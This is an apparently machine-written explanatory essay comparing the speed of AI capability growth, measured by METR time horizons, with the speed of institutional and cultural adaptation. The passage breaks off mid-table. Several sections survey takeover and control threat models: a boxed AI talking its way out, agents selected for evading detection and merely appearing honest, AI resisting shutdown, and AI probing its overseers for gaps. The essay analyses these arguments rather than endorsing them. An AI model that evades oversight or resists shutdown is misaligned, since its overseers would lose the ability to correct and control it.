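# Can human institutions adapt as fast as AI capabilities grow?

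## The speeds being compared and how to measure the gap

In a BBC interview in December 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete with full artificial intelligence and would be superseded. He was comparing the speed of genetic change with the speed of AI. Culture and institutions change faster than genes but more slowly than AI, and arguments about whether humanity can keep up with AI often switch from one of these speeds to another.

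Genes change slowest, because a useful variant spreads only as its carriers leave more surviving children than others do, and a human generation lasts roughly 25 to 30 years. Cultural evolution is the change in knowledge, tools and customs as people copy, alter and select what they learn from one another. It doesn't depend on births, so a good technique can reach a million adults within its inventor's lifetime. Institutions are the part of culture that consists of lasting rules and roles, such as regulators, courts, firms, schools and scientific journals. They usually change more slowly than the ideas of the people inside them, because a new rule needs agreement and often a vote, a budget and staff. AI capability, meaning what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that, now changes noticeably within months.

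An institution adapts by changing its rules, practice or organisation so that it can do its job again in new conditions. It does not have to change as fast as AI capabilities grow. A school whose essay assignments a chatbot can complete needs a different way of assessing pupils, but probably not a different one for every new chatbot. We can calculate how much capabilities grow while the school decides what to do, but it is harder to determine how much of that growth affects the school's job, and the calculation does not show this.

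### Earlier accounts of the gap

The American sociologist William Ogburn named the problem cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that material culture, such as tools and machines, usually changes before the law, custom and organisation that people build around it, which leaves a period of maladjustment. Industrial accidents were one of his examples. Factory machinery injured American workers in large numbers for decades while courts still applied liability rules from an age of hand tools and small workshops, which required injured workers to sue and prove their employer's negligence. Laws that provided compensation without proof of fault came only in the early twentieth century.

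David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason why responding sooner is not always better. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young but do not yet know what harm it will do; once the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma. His example was a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Its members could not have regulated for congestion or exhaust fumes, and by the time those problems were obvious, whole cities relied on the car. Collingridge wanted people to make decisions that would be cheap to reverse rather than rely on better forecasts.

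The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and his co-editors used the phrase in the subtitle of a 2011 book on emerging technologies. Marchant argued that legislators write rules as if the technology will not change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. The 1986 American statute on the privacy of electronic communications is an example of the first cause. Congress wrote it when email providers kept messages only briefly, and it gave weaker protection to email stored for more than 180 days. Two decades later, people were keeping years of email on providers' servers, and the statute treated the older messages almost as abandoned property.

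Ogburn described a delay that follows an invention and eventually ends, while Marchant described a gap that grows. To know which description fits AI, we need to compare how fast AI and institutions change, which depends on whether anyone can measure how fast AI improves.

### The time horizon

The most widely used measure comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured as the time a skilled person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

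To find it they assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. A nine-minute task asks for a bug fix in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one for custom code to make a tool that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, for 2,529 hours in all, and 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 attempted them too. For each model the researchers then fitted a curve that links its chance of success to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that curve as

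ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, α the model's overall ability and β the steepness with which success falls as tasks lengthen. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

The name is misleading. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works alone. On the tasks it completes, a model is typically several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do half of every two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The expert in the comparison is also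 new to the project, closer to a freelance contractor than to an employee who knows it.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour (Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, at around 50 minutes), and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period but 131 days for models since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported public models with horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, or one about every 4.2 months over the 20 months between the March 2025 and November 2026 reports. That is a little slower than the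 reported 3.6 months, but the comparison is weak because the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is much more certain than any single measurement. Before METR added harder tasks, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error of plausible size could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The check didn't cover the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too. The newest results also depend more on judgement than the older ones,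 because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

### What a delay costs

Given a doubling time, the growth in capability during any delay follows at once:

growth during a delay = 2^(delay / doubling time)

If a law takes 36 months to go from first draft to taking effect, and AI models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, those horizons will double ten times in that period, growing 1,024-fold. A law drafted for models that can do one-hour tasks would then take effect when models can do tasks of about 1,000 hours. At the seven-month doubling time of 2025, horizons would double about five times in 36 months, growing about 35-fold.

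| Doubling time | Source | Doublings in 36 months | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Kwa and colleagues, models from 2019 to 2025 | 5.1 | about 35-fold |
| 131 days | METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 8.4 | about 330-fold |
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 10 | about 1,000-fold |

Modest uncertainty about the doubling time produces large uncertainty about projected growth, because the doubling time is in the exponent. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023, with an interval from 129 to 211 days. Over 36 months, the ends of that interval imply growth of about 360-fold and 37-fold. The thousand-fold figure is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

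Growth during the delay depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. If a faster legislature halves the delay to 18 months, the thousand-fold growth falls to 32-fold. The calculation gives the same result if a slower AI industry doubles the doubling time to 7.2 months. The formula also shows that an institution that can tolerate a tenfold change in the systems it governs has about a year to act when the doubling time is 3.6 months.

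All this assumes a constant doubling time, but reported doubling times have been falling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a separate METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities there were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing part of the research. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 to 1.8 months halfway through the 36-month law, the total would be 15 doublings, or more than 30,000-fold growth. If growth slowed instead, the simple formula would overstate the gap.

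The kind of work a doubling time describes also matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the author and investor Ramez Naam, compares figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI with estimates built on METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

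If horizons on everyday work are 33 times shorter than on the benchmark but double just as fast, everyday work trails the benchmark by five doublings, or about 18 months, and the formula still gives the same growth during a given delay. METR has found similar exponential trends at very different levels in several domains, which supports the assumption of equal growth rates. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend from June to October 2026. Four months at one company are too little evidence to settle the question, but if the difference lasts, 3.6 months is the wrong doubling time for most of the work that institutions do or oversee.

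### What lies outside the formula

A thousand-fold increase in time horizon does not mean a thousand-fold increase in ability. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself. One of the 2025 paper's main authors adds, in a note for METR (2026), that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over, because a model that needs help half as often tends to fail in more complicated ways, and each fix then takes longer.

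The time horizon also doesn't measure harm or use. A model might become able to run a week-long software project without becoming more able to help a poisoner, or it might cross a dangerous threshold in a month when its average horizon barely changed. And capability affects an economy only when people use it. Economists call this spread into use diffusion, and it has its own speed. A hospital regulator therefore has more reason to watch what hospitals install than what a laboratory has tested.

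A delay of ten doublings ruins some rules and leaves others unaffected. A rule that banks must refund customers for payments they did not authorise works whether the thief used a forged signature or an AI agent, and it will still work when the agent is a thousand times more capable. But a rule that lists approved software by name goes out of date with the next release. The formula gives the same result for both rules because it measures only how much change a rule has to survive, not how much it can.

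The more serious gap in the evidence is the lack of an agreed measure of whether governance is adequate. AI capability has been measured on hundreds of timed tasks, with error bars, and statisticians debate the shape of the curve. Institutions have no similar curve to compare with METR's. Researchers mostly use regulatory lag instead, the time between a stated starting point (an invention, its wide use or the first serious harm) and a stated response (a first rule, a new law or its enforcement). This lag can be counted, but moving the starting point from invention to first harm can shorten it by decades. It also ignores the quality of the response, so a bad law passed quickly scores better than a good one passed late.

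### Noticing, responding and spreading the gains

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) classifies delays by what an institution is late in doing. The paper covers embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that sense and act in the physical world, but the classification applies more widely.

Observational lag is the time before anyone can reliably see that a technology is in use and what it is doing. In a warehouse, mobile robots may take over the carrying while people go on picking, packing and checking. Everyone keeps a job, so employment statistics do not change, even though the work and the demand for it have. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Liu counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates funded help or delivers material support.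 Speeches and preliminary consultations do not count. Distributive lag is the time from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected. It covers the common case in which owners of the technology gain early while help for those who lost out comes late, or only after formal job loss.

The three often follow one another, but they need not. A government can have excellent data but no agency with the power to act on it, or a quick agency that knows about only a tenth of what firms have installed. Liu therefore wants the time intervals read together with measures of coverage, such as the share of deployments that firms report in a standard form. Liu gives no measured length for any of the lags, and says direct data on where general-purpose robots are at work remain thin.

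They also have different remedies. Speeding up a parliament doesn't help if no one has noticed the change, and the measurement of AI has itself lagged. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and does not test every important release. On 8 May 2026 it added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it published results from harder tasks on 20 November. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, those of the best models would have more than tripled between those dates.

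## The case that slow biology leaves humans unable to compete

Hawking made his remark when asked about the software he used to speak. Intel had just built him a new system, with help from the British start-up SwiftKey, that learned to predict the word he would want next. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) reported that he found primitive AI very useful but feared a machine that could match or surpass people. He said it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up.

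Hawking gave a version with numbers in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* (2014). He thought genetic engineering would eventually improve the human race, but that people would wait about 18 years to see any benefit, roughly the time an engineered baby takes to grow up. Meanwhile, computers were doubling their speed and memory every 18 months, a rule of thumb known as Moore's law. In those 18 years they would double 12 times, making their speed and memory 4,096 times greater. This version assumes faster biological improvement because it relies on deliberate genetic engineering instead of natural selection, which is far slower and need not raise intelligence at all.

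Hawking counted only hardware, so he understated how fast the inputs to AI were growing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year over the long run, or nearly 1,500-fold over 18 years. It also counts growth in spending on hardware (about 2.5-fold a year) and in the efficiency of algorithms (about threefold a year). Multiplied together and rounded down, the three rates give roughly tenfold annual growth in what the field calls effective compute.

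### Where the idea came from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, a process Good called an intelligence explosion. His conclusion was nearly the opposite of Hawking's. He thought human survival depended on building the machine early, and that it would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

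Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would need to do a vast number of things in parallel, even though he expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain. Both views appear in the excerpts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

The comparison with evolution comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He argued that animals mostly solve new problems no faster than natural selection does, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine the results of an action before taking it. Machines that ran these mental trials much faster than humans would, he argued, be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. He expected superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

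Vinge also thought people could neither stop the development of such machines nor confine them. He argued that automation gives such large economic and military advantages that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. On confinement, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over what felt like years to the prisoner, they would surely come up with helpful advice that got the door opened.

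### The argument in four premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human brains change only over generations.
2. People can redesign AI in months, and AI does more and more of the redesigning.
3. When two parties compete, the one that adapts faster wins.
4. Humans and AI will compete.

If all four hold, AI supersedes humans.

There is no dispute that human brains evolve slowly. Suppose carriers of a gene variant leave 10% more surviving children than other people, which would be an enormous advantage. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 10% each generation. A variant that starts in 1% of people would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 to 1,450 years, to reach half the population. The ability to digest milk in adulthood, one of the strongest known cases of recent selection in humans, took thousands of years to become common in northern Europe.

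Natural selection has time for about one generation in the two or three decades that matter here, which is too little to make a noticeable difference to schools or parliaments. The same was true when people first met the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Genes change too slowly to keep up with any technology that improves within a lifetime, including all the ones people have managed to live with. If AI is different, the reason must be some other speed, and the two candidates are how fast a person thinks and how fast institutions respond.

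Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gives the usual figures for thinking speed in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He writes that microprocessors run a million to a billion times faster than neurons. At the lower figure, an AI would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. However, these figures compare the speed of components, not the time taken to finish a task. A language model performs billions of operations to produce a single word, and models are only several times faster than humans on METR's tasks.

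Human thought is slow by other measures too (one estimate puts it at about ten bits per second), but speed does not turn one kind of mind into another. Vinge himself argued that a dog's mind running at very high speed might not produce one human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He thought the machines to worry about would be better minds as well as faster ones.

The argument is stronger when it rests on the speed of institutions rather than the speed of individual thought. People keep banks and armies in check together, through courts, inspectors and elections, and even very clever people can't speed these up much.

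### How much AI speeds up its own development

*Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, an early reply to Hawking by Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, denied that AI would ever advance far enough to redesign itself. Bishop gave three reasons: computers lack understanding, consciousness, and the mathematical insight that the physicist Roger Penrose had argued no algorithm could have. Later AI results have undermined the point about mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list one such result, a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. The other two reasons may be right, but they don't rule out AI redesigning itself, because a program could design a better program without understanding or feeling anything. Bishop himself accepted that machines with no real understanding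 could threaten humanity, for example as autonomous weapons.

The most detailed evidence that AI now helps to build AI comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its systems as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

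Anthropic wrote that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code, not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the best model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

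Its tests of research skill are more informative, and they show where people still matter:

- Claude gets some code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025 the best model averaged a threefold speed-up. By April 2026 it was about 52-fold, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
- On an open problem in AI safety (whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one), two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.
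- Researchers picked 129 moments when a colleague had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the human's move was already strong, it did so only about 20% of the time.

Claude is very good at reaching a goal someone has set, but much less reliable at choosing one. Anthropic argued that this weakness may not slow progress much, because most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the work Claude does best.

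Outside critics were less impressed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026), Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that more AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, but not "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". The magazine also noted that Anthropic had filed days earlier to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had an interest in the result and chose the measure itself, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably because of AI, is better evidence because it concerns the resulting models, and it suggests a much smaller effect than eightfold.

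A rule from computing helps explain the difference. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it becomes. If 80% of the work of building a model went eight times as fast, the whole would go only 3.3 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the limit would be fivefold. Anthropic has met the problem already, since its engineers can no longer review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

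Hawking's "ever increasing rate" needs more than a one-off speed-up. If AI capability x grows at a constant percentage rate k, so that dx/dt = kx, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If each improvement also raises the rate of improvement, so that for example dx/dt = kx², then

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

where x₀ is the capability at the start, and x becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(kx₀). Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the point where it runs to infinity is a singularity. Nothing physical does that, and Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and other friction to bend the curve into an S-shape at some point. They also say that nobody knows where that point is. AI now plainly does a good part of the redesigning, then, but the evidence doesn't show the runaway that Hawking described.

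### Does the faster adapter win?

Bacteria adapt far faster than people do. In good conditions, the gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, or more than 600,000 times per human generation. Bacteria kill people and evolve resistance to antibiotics within years. Yet they have not replaced humans, who have clean water, immune systems that adapt within days, and public institutions that, though slow, pay for new drugs. The side that adapts faster wins when both sides need the same scarce resource and the slower side has no other advantage.

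Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar point with a simple formula. They write the gap between AI and the means of controlling it as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt them. If AI improves faster than control does, G grows. But a growing gap doesn't show that control has failed, because the safeguards may have had room to spare. A constant gap is no comfort either, if it was already too wide. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula can't say which situation we are in.

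Defenders of Hawking's argument can answer that exponential growth quickly uses up even a large margin. At the latest doubling time, a thousandfold margin lasts only three years. They can also point out that bacteria don't plan and so find gaps in safeguards only by chance, while an AI system that can model its overseers may search for those gaps.

### Competition between companies and selection among AI systems

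Hawking pictured humans competing against machines, while Hendrycks starts from rivalry among people. Companies and armies adopt whichever AI agents serve them best, and he argues that this amounts to natural selection among the agents. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI companies offer agents that differ, developers build new versions out of old ones, and customers spread the agents they like.

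The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, such as an agent's readiness to break a rule when nobody is looking, and w is the number of copies each variant leaves. A bar marks an average, and Δz is the change in the trait between a variant and its copies. The first term is selection, which favours rule-breaking only if agents that break rules leave more copies. The second term covers changes made in copying. For example, a developer might train each new version to be more careful than the last, which can cancel the effect of selection.

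A variant spreads over generations, so it spreads faster when generations are shorter. The variant with a 10% advantage that took more than 1,200 years to reach half of humanity would take four years among AI agents if new versions came out monthly, and less if agents wrote their own successors.

Hendrycks expects selection to favor bad traits. An agent told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so in his story it earns more and gets copied more. Managers check an agent's work carefully at first, then less as months pass without a mistake, and firms that keep checking lose to firms that don't. He calls the resulting agents selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread them at others' expense, whatever they intend.

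For now, though, people choose which AI agents to use, and they can select for tameness. Dog breeders have shaped a predator into an animal that mostly wants to please its owner. A business whose AI agent breaks the law may end up in court, and will look for another supplier. Hendrycks replies that buyers can select only for what they see, so an agent that merely appears useful and honest does as well as one that is. His one historical example is the move from chess programs with rules a person could read to neural networks that nobody can fully inspect, which developers made because the networks performed better. This is good evidence that competition can lead people to give up understanding of their systems, but weaker evidence that it produces agents that work against their owners. Hendrycks also grants that unprecedented global coordination could remove the competitive pressure altogether.

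### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes an argument that doesn't depend on selfish agents or a sudden jump in ability. It says that institutions serve people partly because of voting and law, and partly because they need people. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and companies need them to work and buy. People can bargain with an institution that needs them by striking, emigrating or refusing to enlist.

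If AI does the work, that bargaining power shrinks. A government that taxes AI companies rather than wages has less to lose by neglecting its citizens, much as some governments funded by oil are less accountable to their citizens than governments funded by taxes. The changes also reinforce one another, since money made from AI can buy political influence, and politicians can then loosen the rules that protected workers. Nobody needs to seize power for this to happen. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, and by the time people object, they may have little left to bargain with.

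This is perhaps the most serious extension of Hawking's argument, because it shifts the focus from brains to institutions and explains how an institution might adapt quickly but in the wrong direction, by replacing its people to keep up with AI.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such accounts leave out resistance. He notes that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, while real societies also produce strikes, bans, new parties and panics that push the other way. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened, as when a rumour causes a run on a sound bank. He therefore thinks that fear of advanced AI may cause a social upheaval before the technology itself does.

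He is surely right that a smooth slide is unlikely. But conflict doesn't guarantee a good result, and he doesn't claim it does. The disagreement is about timing. Strikes work while employers still need workers, so resistance could lock in protections if it comes early but may have no force later.

### The argument from speed and capability

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that the end would come much more abruptly. Developers grow a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing it line by line, so they can't precisely control what it ends up pursuing. A system that pursued almost anything other than human welfare would have uses for the energy and materials that people depend on, and a reason to avoid being switched off. If it were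 also much more capable than humanity, humanity would lose and get no second attempt.

Speed is one part of that capability. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a machine could think about 10,000 times faster than a person, even if it needed a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neuron firing. They expect the AI to win without claiming to know how, much as someone playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move.

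Unlike a chess player, however, who starts with equal forces and agreed rules, an AI system would start with no factories or army and would depend on someone else's power supply. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a case for extinction needs separate evidence for each step: the first failure, its spread, and the failure of every attempt to intervene, survive and recover. Strong evidence for one step does not support the next. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a capable enough system could get what it lacks by persuading or paying people to supply it. The strength of their conclusion depends on how far intelligence can substitute for resources, which no one has yet measured.

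### What AI systems aim at

Two parties compete only when their aims conflict, or at least when something they both want is scarce. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC in 2014 that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of power, and asks whether people would lose theirs as a result. By power he means roughly whatever helps a wide range of agents reach a wide range of goals, such as money or control of a useful technology. It isn't obvious that one party's gain in power must be another's loss. A country can grow richer without making its neighbours poor, and an AI system that used its power on people's behalf would give them more power.

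The reply is that developers have to give AI systems good aims and make sure they keep them. Money and control are useful for almost any goal, so a system needn't dislike people to compete with them. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that reasoning but add that whether a system seeks power depends on the system and its constraints. The premise that humans and AI will compete therefore rests on a prediction about how well developers can shape what their systems pursue, not on biology.

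### Slow people who govern fast agents

Slow decision-makers already direct faster ones. Shareholders meet once a year and control managers who make decisions every hour. Trading firms run programs that buy and sell in millionths of a second, and people govern them with limits set in advance. On American stock exchanges, trading generally stops for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day. People don't have to think as fast as the program so long as the limits work automatically. When the trading firm Knight Capital lacked good enough limits in August 2012, faulty software cost it about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes.

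But managers are people who need a salary and fear prison, and auditors of about equal ability check their accounts. Vinge's prisoner with the slow-witted masters is meant to show what happens without those conditions. One answer is that people can employ AI to watch AI, so that shareholders and voters each have a fast representative of their own. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument doubt that the people who run organisations would be foolish enough to hand over control without such a representative. Its defenders reply that people can keep formal control after losing real control, just as British ministers govern in the King's name although he does not decide what they do. Whether slow people can govern fast agents seems to depend more on whether the AI that does the checking is trustworthy than on how fast anyone thinks.

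### Comparative advantage

Economists have a reason to think people could keep useful work even if AI were better at everything. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even when one makes every good more cheaply, provided each concentrates on the goods it gives up least to produce. Suppose an hour of computing can produce 1,000 pieces of software or ten legal documents, while an hour of human work can produce one of either. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 100 pieces of software for each document it writes, while a person gives up only one. As long as computing is scarce, it makes sense to leave the documents to people. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), by the economics writer Noah Smith, makes this case.

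The theory predicts that people will have something to trade, but not how much they will earn. In the example, a computer produces ten documents in the hour a person takes to produce one, so nobody would pay the person more than a tenth of the price of an hour of computing. If computing costs $100 an hour, the most a person can earn is $10 an hour. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the maximum wage would drop to $2.50 after one year and about 63 cents after two. It could fall more slowly if demand for AI's other work keeps the price of computing high, or if people keep paying extra for human teachers and nurses. Tasks that AI still can't do would also become bottlenecks, and the people who do them could charge more.

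Horses also had a comparative advantage in some work, but the number of horses and mules in America fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about three million in 1960, because tractors and lorries had made most of them worth less than their feed. Unlike horses, people can own shares in companies and vote, so even with very low wages they could live on part of what AI produces, provided that property law and elections still work in their favour.

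## The case that humans adapt through culture, not genes

People coped with the steam engine and electricity by changing what they knew and how they organised themselves. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson have built a theory of human evolution around this ability. They hold that people inherit genes from their parents and skills, tools and rules from anyone they learn from. People can improve what they have learned and pass the improvement on within a lifetime. If so, the slow pace of genetic change, Hawking's starting point, does not limit how fast humans can adapt.

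### What one clever person cannot invent

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, illustrate the theory with Sir John Franklin's expedition, which searched for the Northwest Passage in the 1840s. Ice trapped his ships for two winters, the second at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone eventually died of starvation and scurvy. Inuit had lived around that island for at least 700 years. They wore fitted caribou-skin clothing, heated snow houses with lamps that burned seal fat, and caught seals at their breathing holes with multi-part harpoons. The British had the same brains as the Inuit and two years to learn to survive there, but they could not work out from scratch what Inuit had developed over many generations.

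Boyd and colleagues conclude that populations, not individuals, invent complex tools. Someone makes a small improvement, often without knowing why it works. Others copy it, and the next generation starts from there. Natural selection also produces elaborate artefacts, such as the woven nests of African weaver birds, but far more slowly, and each species usually has one design across its whole range.

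Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, explain the difference in speed with a formula that animal breeders use:

ΔZ = h²S / G

Here ΔZ is the change in a trait per unit of time, and h² is heritability, the share of the differences between individuals that comes from inheritance. S measures how much the individuals who breed, or whom others copy, differ from the average. G is the generation time. For human genes, G is the age at which people have children. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be seconds. Learners can also raise S by choosing to copy the best hunter in the village, but they can't choose whose genes they inherit. A toolmaker can also change a design on purpose, while genetic mutations are random.

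The formula shows that culture can change faster than genes, but not that it usually does. Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while biologists have watched the beaks of Darwin's finches in the Galápagos Islands change from one year to the next.

### Arrowheads and jawbones

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, made the first systematic comparison. He took 573 rates of change in technologies from the archaeological literature, mostly on North America, and 503 rates of change in animal bodies from existing collections. The technologies included arrowheads, cooking pots, pit houses and the stems of clay pipes. He used only traits that can be put on a ruler, such as length or thickness, and measured their rates in darwins:

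rate = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

where x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. A trait that grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) in a million years changes at one darwin. Because the formula uses logarithms, only proportions matter, so a 10% increase counts the same for a pot as for a house.

The average rate of change was 4,709 darwins for technologies and 3,187 for animals. The fastest-changing technology was iron and steel arrowheads and other projectile points in Saskatchewan, at 614,969 darwins, about twice the fastest animal rate. That rate is equivalent to growing 85% in one year.

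These averages are misleading, because both kinds of rate fall as the interval between measurements gets longer. One reason is that traits reverse. A beak that grows in dry years and shrinks in wet ones may change a lot each year but hardly at all over a century. Traits also reach limits. An arrowhead can't get longer for ever, so its length levels off and its average rate of change falls as more time passes. Archaeologists can usually date recent objects at shorter intervals than ancient ones, which helps to explain why culture seems to speed up towards the present.

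Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the two lines at the same interval. Over one year, the typical rate for technologies was 21,989 darwins. Darwins measure the change in ln x per million years, so ln x changes by 0.022 in one year, an increase of 2.2% (e^0.022 = 1.022). Over 1,000 years, the typical rate was only 348.5 darwins, but ln x changes by 0.3485 in that time, and the trait grows by 42%.

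| Interval | Typical change in technologies | Typical change in animal bodies |
|---|---|---|
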